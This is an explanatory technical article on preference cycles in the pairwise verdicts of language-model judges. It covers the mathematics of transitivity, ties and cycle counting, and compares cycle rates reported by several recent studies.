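# Preference cycles in the verdicts of language-model judges and reasoning judges

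## What is a preference cycle, and which kinds of judge can produce one?

A preference cycle is a set of three verdicts in which a judge prefers response A to response B, B to C, and C to A. The judges here are language models. Developers use them instead of human graders, who are slow and expensive, to compare language models' responses to the same prompt.

Take the prompt "At what temperature does water boil?" and three responses:

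- A: "100 °C."
- B: "100 °C at sea level, and less at altitude."
- C: "100 °C at sea level, and less at altitude: about 93 °C at 2,000 metres."

Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C two at a time, and each verdict is defensible on its own. The judge picks A over B because the user asked for one figure and A gives it without padding. It picks B over C because C's second figure adds little but length. It picks C over A because A doesn't mention altitude.

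No ranking of the three responses agrees with all three verdicts, because whichever response is ranked first has lost to one of the others. Anyone who needs a single best response, or a consistent set of labels to train on, has to overrule at least one of the verdicts.

### The graders

Whether a grader can produce a preference cycle depends mostly on what it reads before it answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the two basic designs as functions. A pointwise model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, while a pairwise model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the better one. Either design can also include written reasoning, which gives the five graders below. The proof in the next part explains the last column.

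| Grader | What goes in | What comes out | Can its verdicts cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt, one response | One number, the same on every run | No |
| Pairwise judge | Prompt, two responses | The better response, or a tie | Yes |
| Single-response judge | Prompt, one response | A score written as text | Only if the score changes between comparisons |
| Reasoning judge, pairwise form | Prompt, two responses | Reasoning, then a verdict or two scores | Yes |
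| Reasoning judge, scoring form | Prompt, one response | Reasoning, then a score | Only if the score changes between comparisons |

A scalar reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a number instead of the next word. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as taking the prompt and response as one text and using a linear projection to turn its last internal state into the score. The same response gets the same score every time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a weakness, because scoring the response again never improves the estimate.

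The score is easy to use, though. Best-of-n selection samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the model scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the score as the reward, and training pushes a model towards responses that earn a high reward.

A suitable prompt can make a language model a pairwise judge without adding a special layer. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) give the judge an article and two summaries of it, ask which is better on one criterion, such as coherence, and tell it to answer with only "A" or "B". Verdicts like these can serve as training labels. For *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled pairs of responses to 80,000 prompts, and the labels became part of the training data for a new judge.

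The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* compares exactly two responses at a time and may not declare a tie, so the paper uses two kinds of tournament to pick one response out of many. A knockout tournament eliminates the loser of each comparison and needs n − 1 comparisons. A round-robin tournament compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and turns the wins and losses into ratings that can serve as rewards. For 32 candidate responses, the number in the paper's best-of-n tests, a knockout needs 31 comparisons and a round-robin needs 496.

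Wang and colleagues use a simpler method to get rewards from a pairwise judge. They count how many of the other sampled responses each response beats. They acknowledge that the verdicts can form cycles, and they add a repair step. Without that step, A, B and C in the boiling-water example would each have one win and get the same reward.

A judge can also score one response at a time. Gupta and Kumar ask the same models for a whole number from 1 to 5. Scoring 8 summaries this way takes 8 calls, while comparing every pair once takes 28. Like a scalar reward model, the judge gives each response a number, but it writes that number as text, and text generation usually involves a random choice among likely words. *IRPM* (2026), which trains a judge of this sort, therefore treats the score as a random draw rather than a fixed property of the response.

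A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it commits to an answer, either because the prompt asks for one or because training rewarded it. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained such a judge in four forms on the same 22,000 pairs of responses:

- It reads two responses and gives a verdict.
- It reads two responses and scores both, and the higher score wins.
- It reads two responses, scores both and also gives a verdict, which is what counts.
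- It reads one response and scores it from 0 to 10.

Whitehouse and colleagues call the single-response form inherently consistent, by which they mean that it cannot have position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. But it can produce ties. On a benchmark of responses with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter version gave both responses the same score in 9.4 percent of pairs. Its pairwise counterpart, even after training on both orders, changed its verdict in 36.8 percent of pairs when the responses switched places.

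### Why fixed scores cannot cycle

Write s(A) for the score of response A, and say that A beats B when s(A) is greater than s(B). The proof takes two lines:

1. If A beats B and B beats C, then $s(A) > s(B)$ and $s(B) > s(C)$.
2. Hence $s(A) > s(C)$, so A beats C, and C cannot beat A.

The same argument rules out longer cycles, since no number is greater than itself.

Step 2 uses s(B) twice, so it works only if B has the same score in both comparisons. A grader that reads both responses at once can score B differently next to A than next to C. For the boiling-water responses, it might give 8 to A and 7 to B, then 8 to B and 7 to C, then 8 to C and 6 to A. Each verdict matches its scores, but together the three verdicts form a cycle. A pairwise judge that gives only a verdict has no scores, so step 2 doesn't apply to it.

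So the two-score form of J1 can produce a cycle even though it outputs numbers. A judge labelled "pointwise" can too. Liu and colleagues use that label for DeepSeek-GRM, which reads any number of responses together and writes a score for each. If one call contains A, B and C, the model returns three scores, which give a ranking. If three calls contain one pair each, it returns six scores, two for each response, and a cycle is possible.

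A judge that scores one response at a time breaks step 2 in another way if it generates a new score for every comparison, because B may get a 4 when compared with A and a 3 when compared with C. The proof holds again if the judge scores each response once and reuses that score.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, warn that converting single-response scores into pairwise verdicts may introduce new inconsistencies, depending on how fine the scale is and how consistently the judge applies it. They are right about consistency, for the reason just given. But a coarse scale does not seem to cause inconsistencies as long as each response keeps its score and only equal scores count as ties. It produces more ties, but if A ties with B and B ties with C, A still ties with C.

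Scores can be wrong without producing a cycle. For example, a reward model that measured only length would never cycle. The proof doesn't cover pairwise judges, but a pairwise judge won't necessarily cycle.

### Transitivity, ties and the cycle rate

Verdicts are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. This definition doesn't cover ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) requires a judge's verdicts to form a weak total order, which is a ranking that allows ties.

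Three verdicts, each a win, a loss or a tie, can combine in 27 ways, and 13 of them fit a ranking that allows ties. The other 14 breach transitivity, and Xu and colleagues list the same number. Only two of the 14 are preference cycles, one in each direction. The other 12 are tie violations, meaning breaches that involve at least one tie.

Some tie violations are stronger evidence of an inconsistent judge than others. In six of the 12 patterns, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C (or the same with the letters rearranged). A judge that gives each response a fixed score can produce these patterns if it calls close scores a tie. For example, if A, B and C score 7.6, 7.3 and 7.0 and any gap below 0.5 counts as a tie, only A and C are far enough apart for a win. In the other six patterns, A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. Fixed scores can't produce these, because the gap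 between A and C is the sum of two gaps that were each big enough for a win.

The measured rate of transitivity violations therefore depends heavily on how a researcher defines a tie. Xu and colleagues read the judge's preference as a probability and treated anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. With GPT-3.5-Turbo judging three models of clearly different strength, its preferences violated transitivity on 21.4 percent of prompts, compared with 1.1 percent without the tie band. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a study from the same year that attributes 85 to 90 percent of transitivity violations to ties.

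The cycle rate is the share of all triples of responses to a prompt that form a preference cycle. A triple that contains a tie never counts as a cycle. When there are no ties, longer cycles don't need to be counted separately, because each contains a cycle of three responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

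A judge that tossed a fair coin for every verdict would have a cycle rate of 25 percent. Three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them are cycles:

- A beats B, B beats C, C beats A
- B beats A, C beats B, A beats C

The guessing rate is the baseline for every cycle rate. A rate of 4 percent is about a sixth of what pure guessing produces, so it is not as close to zero as it looks. This baseline assumes that the judge must pick a winner. If a guessing judge picked win, loss or tie with equal chance for each pair, 14 of the 27 combinations would violate transitivity in some way, but only 2 (7.4 percent) would be cycles. A tie option can therefore lower a judge's cycle rate without making the judge any better.

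Other published measures have different baselines. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a non-transitivity ratio as the share of subsets of k responses that contain any breach of transitivity. Its "circular" category also includes cases where A beats B, B beats C and A ties with C. If verdicts are coin flips with no ties, the ratio is 25 percent for subsets of three, 62.5 percent for four and 88 percent for five, so a figure for larger subsets looks much worse than a cycle rate from the same verdicts.

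Gupta and Kumar compared 8 summaries of each article, which gives 28 pairs and 56 triples, so one cycle is a rate of 1.8 percent. Their highest rate for a single article was 30.4 percent, or 17 cycles, when Mistral-Small-3.1 judged the summaries' coherence. Picking the winner of each pair by coin flip would produce 14 cycles on average.

Checking triples one by one is unnecessary. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that goes back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who counted cycles to measure the reliability of judges long before language models. If response i wins $w_i$ of its comparisons and there are no ties, the number of cycles is

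$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

The sum counts the transitive triples, because exactly one response beats the other two in a transitive triple and none does in a cycle. A perfect ranking of eight responses has win counts of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the sum is 56 and T is zero.

Reversing one verdict in that ranking can create several cycles or none, depending on how far apart the two responses are. If they are neighbours, the result is another perfect ranking, with no cycles. If the third response now beats the first, the win counts become 6, 6, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sum drops to 55, and there is one cycle. If the last response beats the first, there are six cycles, a rate of 10.7 percent. The cycle rate therefore depends on which verdicts are reversed as well as how many. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes a measure that comes closer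 to counting the reversed verdicts, which is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to leave a weak total order. That number is one in both of the cases with cycles.

A judge can produce more cycles than coin flips would on average. Eight responses can have at most 20 cycles, or 35.7 percent of triples, and this maximum percentage falls towards 25 as the number of responses grows. Pokharel and colleagues report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum possible number. It runs from 0 to 1, but a coin-flipping judge with eight responses averages 0.3, so a value somewhat above zero doesn't show that a judge is doing more than guessing.

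### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual bridge between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning. With scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, A beats B 73 percent of the time, B beats C 73 percent of the time, and A beats C 88 percent of the time. Developers commonly use this formula to train scalar reward models on pairs of responses in which a human or a judge has marked the better one. Training adjusts the scores to make the marked winners as probable as possible.

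The formula also predicts the size of a preference, which lets Xu and colleagues detect inconsistencies too mild to form a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its own responses won 50 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68 percent of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus's. From these rates, the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's responses would win 68 percent of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72 percent.

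Bradley-Terry probabilities cannot form a cycle. For A to be the likely winner over B, B over C and C over A, the differences $s_A - s_B$, $s_B - s_C$ and $s_C - s_A$ would all have to be positive, but they add up to zero. A reward model trained on labels that contain such a cycle can therefore only fit a compromise between them. Individual verdicts drawn from these probabilities can still form a cycle by chance, about 13 percent of the time when the scores are 2, 1 and 0.

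## How often do language-model judges produce cycles?

In most published measurements, less than 5 percent of triples form preference cycles when a language-model judge has to pick a winner. A judge that picked at random would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. The share of prompts with at least one cycle is much higher, because a prompt with many responses has many triples. The figures are also higher when a study counts tie violations.

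### When the judge has to pick a winner

Gupta and Kumar (April 2026) made the most direct count of cycles. They took 30 articles from SummEval, a collection of articles with machine-written summaries and human ratings, and kept 8 summaries of each. Four judges compared every pair of summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each judge compared each pair three times per criterion, for a total of 40,320 calls. Three calls cannot be split evenly between a pair's two possible orders, so some position bias probably remains in the verdicts.

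The table gives the mean cycle rate over the 30 articles and, in brackets, the share of articles with at least one cycle.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% (33%) | 1.2% (37%) | 3.3% (67%) | 1.1% (37%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% (47%) | 1.3% (43%) | 2.6% (53%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% (50%) | 2.5% (57%) | 2.4% (60%) | 2.3% (50%) |
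| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% (50%) | 3.6% (63%) | 3.4% (53%) | 2.9% (53%) |

Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide serious inconsistency on particular articles, and they are right about Mistral-Small-3.1. Its 4.1 percent cycle rate on coherence amounts to about 69 cycles among 1,680 triples, and 17 of them come from one article, which has a rate of 30.4 percent. If each triple independently had a 4.1 percent chance of being a cycle, about 90 percent of articles would have at least one. Only 50 percent do, so the cycles are clustered. Some clustering is expected because a single misplaced verdict among eight summaries can create up to six cycles.

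The cycles from Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, are roughly what a low, even rate would produce. With 56 triples per article and a 0.8 percent chance of a cycle in each, about 36 percent of articles would have at least one cycle. The observed share is 33 percent, and no article has more than two.

The paper says that the median article has no cycles for any judge, but its table for coherence gives a median of zero only for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. For Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1, the table gives 1.8 percent, or one cycle. Exactly half the articles have a cycle for those two judges, so the median depends on the convention used to calculate it. In 8 of the 16 combinations of judge and criterion, all on criteria other than coherence, more than half the articles have a cycle, so the median cannot be zero.

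Gupta and Kumar also conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. They base this mainly on a separate experiment with scores from 1 to 5. The cycle rates don't support it well, because they vary more between judges than between criteria. The four judges' average rates range from 1.6 percent for Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 percent for Mistral-Small-3.1, while the averages for the four criteria range only from 2.1 percent for relevance to 2.9 percent for fluency. Neither ranking is reliable with only 30 articles.

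Xu and colleagues found similar rates in 2025 with a different design. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with stored responses from many models, and picked four trios of models to compare. The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, each compared every pair of responses four times, twice in each order, and the average of the four probabilities decided the winner. Three responses form only one triple, so the share of instructions with a cycle is also the cycle rate.

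| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

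The highest cycle rate in the table is 2.86 percent (23 of 805 instructions). It occurs in the trio whose models are closest in strength.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports clearly higher cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. These are probably percentages of testable triples only. The paper classes a triple as not testable if B has beaten both A and C, because comparing A with C then can't affect transitivity. If the letters are arbitrary, B comes first in a third of transitive triples. If the paper drops those triples from the total, Gemini-2.5's 15.3 percent would be about 10.7 percent of all triples, which is still more than twice the highest rate in Gupta and Kumar's table.

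### How ties change the count

The larger percentages in Xu and colleagues' results come from their tie band of 0.475 to 0.525. Nearly all of the increase must be tie violations, because three preferences that form a cycle outside the band also form one when there is no band. Adding the band therefore can't increase the number of cycles. With the band, GPT-4-Turbo's worst trio has 68 violations, of which at most 23 are cycles, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's first trio has 172, of which at most 9 are cycles.

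Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is more non-transitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but this doesn't hold for cycles proper. GPT-3.5-Turbo has two to six times as many violations when the band is included. Without the band, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 42 cycles over the four trios and GPT-4-Turbo produced 43.

They attribute the gap to GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly following the position of a response, so that its preferences in the two orders cancel and average close to one half. Averages near the edge of the tie band easily produce tie violations, as close fixed scores do. These violations are a sign that the judge barely distinguishes responses by quality, which is a different fault from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pokharel and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that intransitivity gets worse with weaker judges, but that claim needs the same qualification.

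### Inconsistency that falls short of a cycle

Counting violations gives the same weight to very different cases. Suppose a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C. The triple counts as a cycle whether A's chance against C is 0 or 49 percent. Xu and colleagues therefore add a soft measure, called Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation, which uses the Bradley-Terry model as its standard of consistency:

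1. Turn each observed probability into a gap between scores, $s_{AB} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1 - p_{AB}}$.
2. Predict each pair from the other two. For A against B, the prediction is $\hat{p}_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{AC} - s_{BC})}}$.
3. Measure how far each prediction lies from the observed probability, and average over the three pairs.

The distance in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. (The paper prints the formula in step 2 without the minus sign, which would give B's chance of winning instead of A's. Its definition of the score gap implies the sign used here.)

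For example, a judge might prefer A to B with probability 70 percent, B to C with 70 percent and A to C with 60 percent. These preferences don't form a cycle, but the soft measure is above zero because their sizes are inconsistent. The first two figures predict 84 percent for A against C rather than 60, and the last two predict 39 percent for A against B rather than 70.

GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.112 and 0.143 on the four trios, lowest where the models differed most and highest where they were closest. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about twice as high, between 0.259 and 0.265, even though it produced no more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo. This may be partly because the formula, as written in the paper, computes the divergence before averaging over calls, so a bias towards the first position raises the score even when it cancels out across the two orders.

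A score above zero also does not prove intransitivity. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with 90 percent probability each, its preferences still rank A first, B second and C third. The soft measure registers a deviation because the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 98.8 percent preference for A over C. The measure tests whether the judge's preferences fit that model, which is a stricter requirement than transitivity.

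### Why whole models almost never cycle

AlpacaEval is meant to rank models, so Xu and colleagues also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions to get a win rate for each pair of models. By these win rates, none of the 1,140 possible trios of the 20 models formed a cycle.

When Xu and colleagues kept one randomly chosen call per comparison instead of averaging four, the noisier results contained a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Over 50 repetitions, the soft measure for whole models averaged 0.00054, compared with 0.00040 for the full procedure. Both values are hundreds of times smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's scores on single instructions.

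Xu and colleagues think that cycles on single instructions are too rare to affect the averages, and the arithmetic supports them. GPT-4-Turbo's worst trio had 23 cycles in 805 instructions. If all 23 ran in the same direction with complete certainty, and the other 782 instructions split evenly, each model would beat the next with a win rate of 51.4 percent. A difference of even a few points between two models on the remaining instructions would outweigh the cycles. In practice, some cycles will also run in the opposite direction and cancel others.

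However, averages can cycle even when the verdicts on each instruction don't, so the rarity of cycles on single instructions doesn't fully explain the result. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose a judge ranks responses from models A, B and C in that order on one instruction, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. Each ranking is transitive, but A beats B on two of the three instructions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The absence of cycles among the 20 models therefore also means that their relative strengths don't vary between kinds of instruction in this way, at least in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts.

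This is reassuring for leaderboards but much less so for training labels and best-of-n selection, which use verdicts on single prompts rather than an average over 805.

### Counting the verdicts that would have to change

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) covers more judges than the other studies but doesn't report a cycle rate. Its benchmark, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. The questions come from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard set.

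Each of 13 judges compared the 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The judges wrote an explanation before each verdict and could declare a tie. The verdict $y_{ij}$, with answer i shown first and answer j second, is 1 if i wins, −1 if j wins and 0 for a tie. If position doesn't affect a judge's verdicts, then $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$ for every pair.

Sage's first metric, Intra-Pair Instability (IPI), is the share of pairs that fail this test:

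$$\text{IPI} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}}{15}$$

A pair fails if the judge picks the answer shown first in both orders, picks the answer shown second in both orders, or declares a win in one order and a tie in the other.

The second metric, Weak Total Order Violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

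The paper presents the two metrics as measures of separate faults, one local and one global. They overlap heavily, though. In any ranking, i stands in the same relation to j whichever answer the judge reads first. If the two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, at least one of them has to change, no matter which ranking one chooses. There are 15 × IPI such pairs, and no two pairs share a verdict. Hence, for every question and for the average over questions,

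$$\text{TOV} \geq 15 \times \text{IPI}.$$

The table applies this to eight of the thirteen judges. The last column is the hard-set TOV minus the changes that order-dependent pairs make unavoidable.

| Judge | Easy set, TOV | Hard set, IPI | Hard set, 15 × IPI | Hard set, TOV | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.091 | 0.250 | 3.750 | 4.079 | 0.329 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.326 | 0.269 | 4.035 | 4.350 | 0.315 |
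| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.485 | 0.331 | 4.965 | 5.183 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.759 | 0.396 | 5.940 | 6.362 | 0.422 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.158 | 0.436 | 6.540 | 6.700 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.485 | 0.460 | 6.900 | 7.756 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.496 | 0.502 | 7.530 | 7.865 | 0.335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.410 | 0.573 | 8.595 | 8.869 | 0.274 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro did best on both sets. The paper's abstract says that even the top models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. This matches the result for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was inconsistent on 25 percent of pairs, but GPT-5-Chat, the only GPT-5 model among the judges, was inconsistent on 43.6 percent.

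For Gemini-2.5-Pro, 3.75 of the 4.079 changes, or 92 percent, follow from order-dependent pairs alone. Across all thirteen judges, that share is between 89 and 98 percent on the hard set and at least 94 percent on the easy set. As this overlap would suggest, the two metrics have similar rank correlations with judges' error rates on RewardBench 2, at 0.890 for IPI and 0.879 for TOV.

The remainder limits how many questions can have a stable cycle, in which a judge's preferences on three pairs of answers form a cycle and each preference holds in both orders. Removing such a cycle requires reversing at least one preference, which means changing both verdicts on that pair, so a question with a stable cycle adds at least 2 to the remainder. The share of questions with a stable cycle is therefore at most half the average remainder, or about 16 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 8 percent for GPT-5-Chat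 and 43 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The true shares are probably well below these ceilings. Tie violations among stable pairs also add at least 2 to the remainder, so it includes both cycles and tie violations. It grows further when neither verdict on an order-dependent pair fits the best ranking. On the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Pro's remainder for mathematics questions is 0.766, more than twice its overall figure. Ties may explain this, since several answers to a mathematics question can be equally correct, but the published scores can't confirm it.

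Sage's scores don't show that cycles are rare in ordinary use, either. If a developer compares each pair only once, pairs whose verdicts depend on presentation order can form cycles. Sage counts the contradictory verdicts on those pairs as instability rather than as cycles.

### The human baseline

Sage also tested twenty graduate students, who compared answers to a sample of 50 questions from the easy and hard sets. On the easy set, their IPI was 0.145 and their TOV was 2.239. On the hard set, their IPI was 0.332, level with Qwen3-235B-A22B, and their TOV was 6.523, close to Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite's 6.571.

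*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* takes these figures as evidence that human judgment lacks strict transitivity, but the study's design can't establish that about any individual. To prevent people from remembering their earlier answers, the researchers gave the two presentation orders of each pair to different annotators. If one annotator always prefers the shorter answer and another always prefers the longer one, both are consistent, yet every pair they share counts as unstable.

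Disagreement between people can also produce cycles, for the same reason that averaging over instructions can. The hard-set figures fit this explanation. Order-dependent pairs account for 4.98 of the 6.523 changes, and the remaining 1.543 is nearly twice the largest remainder for any language-model judge. One might expect a larger remainder if the 30 verdicts on a question come from several people with different tastes rather than from a single language-model judge.

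A fairer comparison would have one person judge all the pairs for a question in both orders, with enough time in between to forget the first round. Another option would be to give the two orders to two different language models and see how much their joint scores rise. Until someone does either, the human baseline measures how well a group of graders agrees, and doesn't show whether a single person cycles more or less often than a judge such as Gemini-2.5-Pro.

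### Judges released in 2026

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (September 2026) reports cycle rates for two small judges released in 2026, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. No rates appear to have been published for any other judge released that year, including the larger models.

In the paper, Brocai and Becker had these two judges and four other small ones compare human-written texts. One set was 200 excerpts from school texts, and the judges had to say which of two excerpts was easier to understand. The other was 200 student essays on the same topic, and comparing these is closer to comparing responses to one prompt. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed.

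The cycle rate was 0.0 percent for all six judges on both the excerpts and the essays. Tie violations were common. For GPT-5.4-nano, they made up 10.7 percent of triples for the excerpts and 15.6 percent for the essays. For GPT-5.4-mini, they made up 9.9 percent and 13.8 percent. Gemma-3-4B, an older model from Google, changed its verdict on 78 percent of the excerpt pairs when the texts switched places. Its tie violation rate was 27.2 percent for the excerpts and 29.3 percent for the essays.

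The zeros aren't evidence that newer judges have stopped cycling, since Gemma-3-4B also scored zero. The procedure removes most opportunities for a cycle by turning every verdict that changes with the order of the answers into a tie. Three preferences can count as a cycle only if the judge holds each of them in both orders.

The number of triples may also have been small. Apart from one figure of 4.9 percent, the rates for triples with two wins and a tie are all 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 or 0.9 percent. Rates spaced like this would arise if each test had only a few hundred triples. In a sample of that size, a judge with a true cycle rate of 1 percent could easily produce no cycles. Still, twelve zeros in a row suggest that stable cycles are rare under this procedure.

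### Why the rates don't share a scale

Some of the figures are shares of triples, some are shares of prompts, and Sage's TOV is a number of verdicts. A share of prompts is hard to interpret without the number of responses per prompt, because more responses form more triples. If 2 percent of triples are cycles, the expected number of cycles per prompt is 0.02 with three responses, about 1 with eight and about 99 with 32.

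Cycle rates are easier to compare across studies that use different numbers of responses, provided that the rates stay constant as that number grows. Pokharel and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2026 with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models as judges, which ranked people for homelessness services and emergency care. The judges' coefficient of consistency levelled off as the number of cases increased, as it would with a constant cycle rate. In data simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, the coefficient kept rising. The assumption therefore seems to hold for some real tasks, but it may not hold for others.

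The coefficient itself also needs care. For an even number of cases n and a cycle rate r, it equals

$$\zeta = 1 - r \cdot \frac{4(n-1)}{n+2}.$$

A cycle rate of 4 percent gives a coefficient of 0.89 with eight cases, and the coefficient approaches 0.84 as the number of cases grows. Two judges with the same cycle rate can therefore have different coefficients only because one ranked more cases.

The treatment of ties and repeated calls matters at least as much, because averaging over both presentation orders, or counting disagreements between them as ties, can remove a cycle before it is counted. Gupta and Kumar made the judge choose a winner three times per pair. Xu and colleagues averaged four probabilities over both orders and reported results with and without a tie band. Sage let the judges declare a tie and kept the verdicts from both orders. Brocai and Becker turned disagreements between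 the orders into ties.

GPT-4o-mini had the second-lowest cycle rate on coherence among Gupta and Kumar's four judges, but the second-worst TOV among Sage's thirteen on the hard set. These results are compatible because the cycle rate counts cycles in forced choices between summaries, while TOV mostly counts how often the verdict depended on which answer came first.

The most comparable cycle rates are Gupta and Kumar's and those of Xu and colleagues without the tie band. Both are shares of triples in which every comparison has a winner, and they range from about 0.2 to 4.1 percent. The two studies still differ in their prompts, in how close the responses are in quality, and in how they handle position. The table therefore lists what each study counted next to its result, and its rows are not a ranking of judges.

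| Study | Judge | What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar, April 2026 | Llama-3.1-70B | Cycles, share of triples, range over four criteria | 0.8–3.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | Same | 1.3–2.6% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | Same | 2.2–2.5% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | Same | 2.9–4.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, share of instructions with three responses each | 0.2–2.9% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 0.2–2.0% |
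| | GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles and tie violations, same instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 20.9–22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, February 2026 | GPT-4o | Cycles, probably as a share of testable triples | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | Same | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | Same | 15.3% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, December 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Verdicts to change out of 30, hard set | 4.08, at least 3.75 of them due to order |
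| | GPT-5-Chat | Same | 6.70, at least 6.54 due to order |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 8.87, at least 8.60 due to order |
| *Pair Difficulty Matters*, September 2026 | GPT-5.4-nano | Cycles, share of triples, changed verdicts counted as ties | 0.0%, plus 10.7–15.6% tie violations |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | Same | 0.0%, plus 9.9–13.8% tie violations |

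## Why do judges' verdicts form cycles?

Most cycles seem to arise when a judge can barely tell two responses apart. Chance or presentation order can then decide the verdict, and a few such verdicts are enough to form a cycle. A judge can also have a stable cyclic preference because it weighs several criteria, but the published evidence for this is limited. Ties explain most of the higher rates of transitivity violations, though few of those violations are cycles.

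### Noise

Suppose a judge has a true order, with A above B and B above C, and gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only the last verdict is wrong, so the probability is $e(1-e)^2$.
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The first two verdicts are wrong, so the probability is $e^2(1-e)$.

The cycle rate is the sum:

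$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 5 percent gives a cycle rate of 4.75 percent, and an error rate of 50 percent, which is the same as flipping a coin, gives 25 percent. An error rate of only 0.8 to 4.3 percent would produce the cycle rates of 0.8 to 4.1 percent that Gupta and Kumar measured. However, they called each judge three times per pair. If the majority of the three calls decided each pair and the errors were independent, a single call could be wrong 5 to 12.5 percent of the time and still produce these cycle rates.

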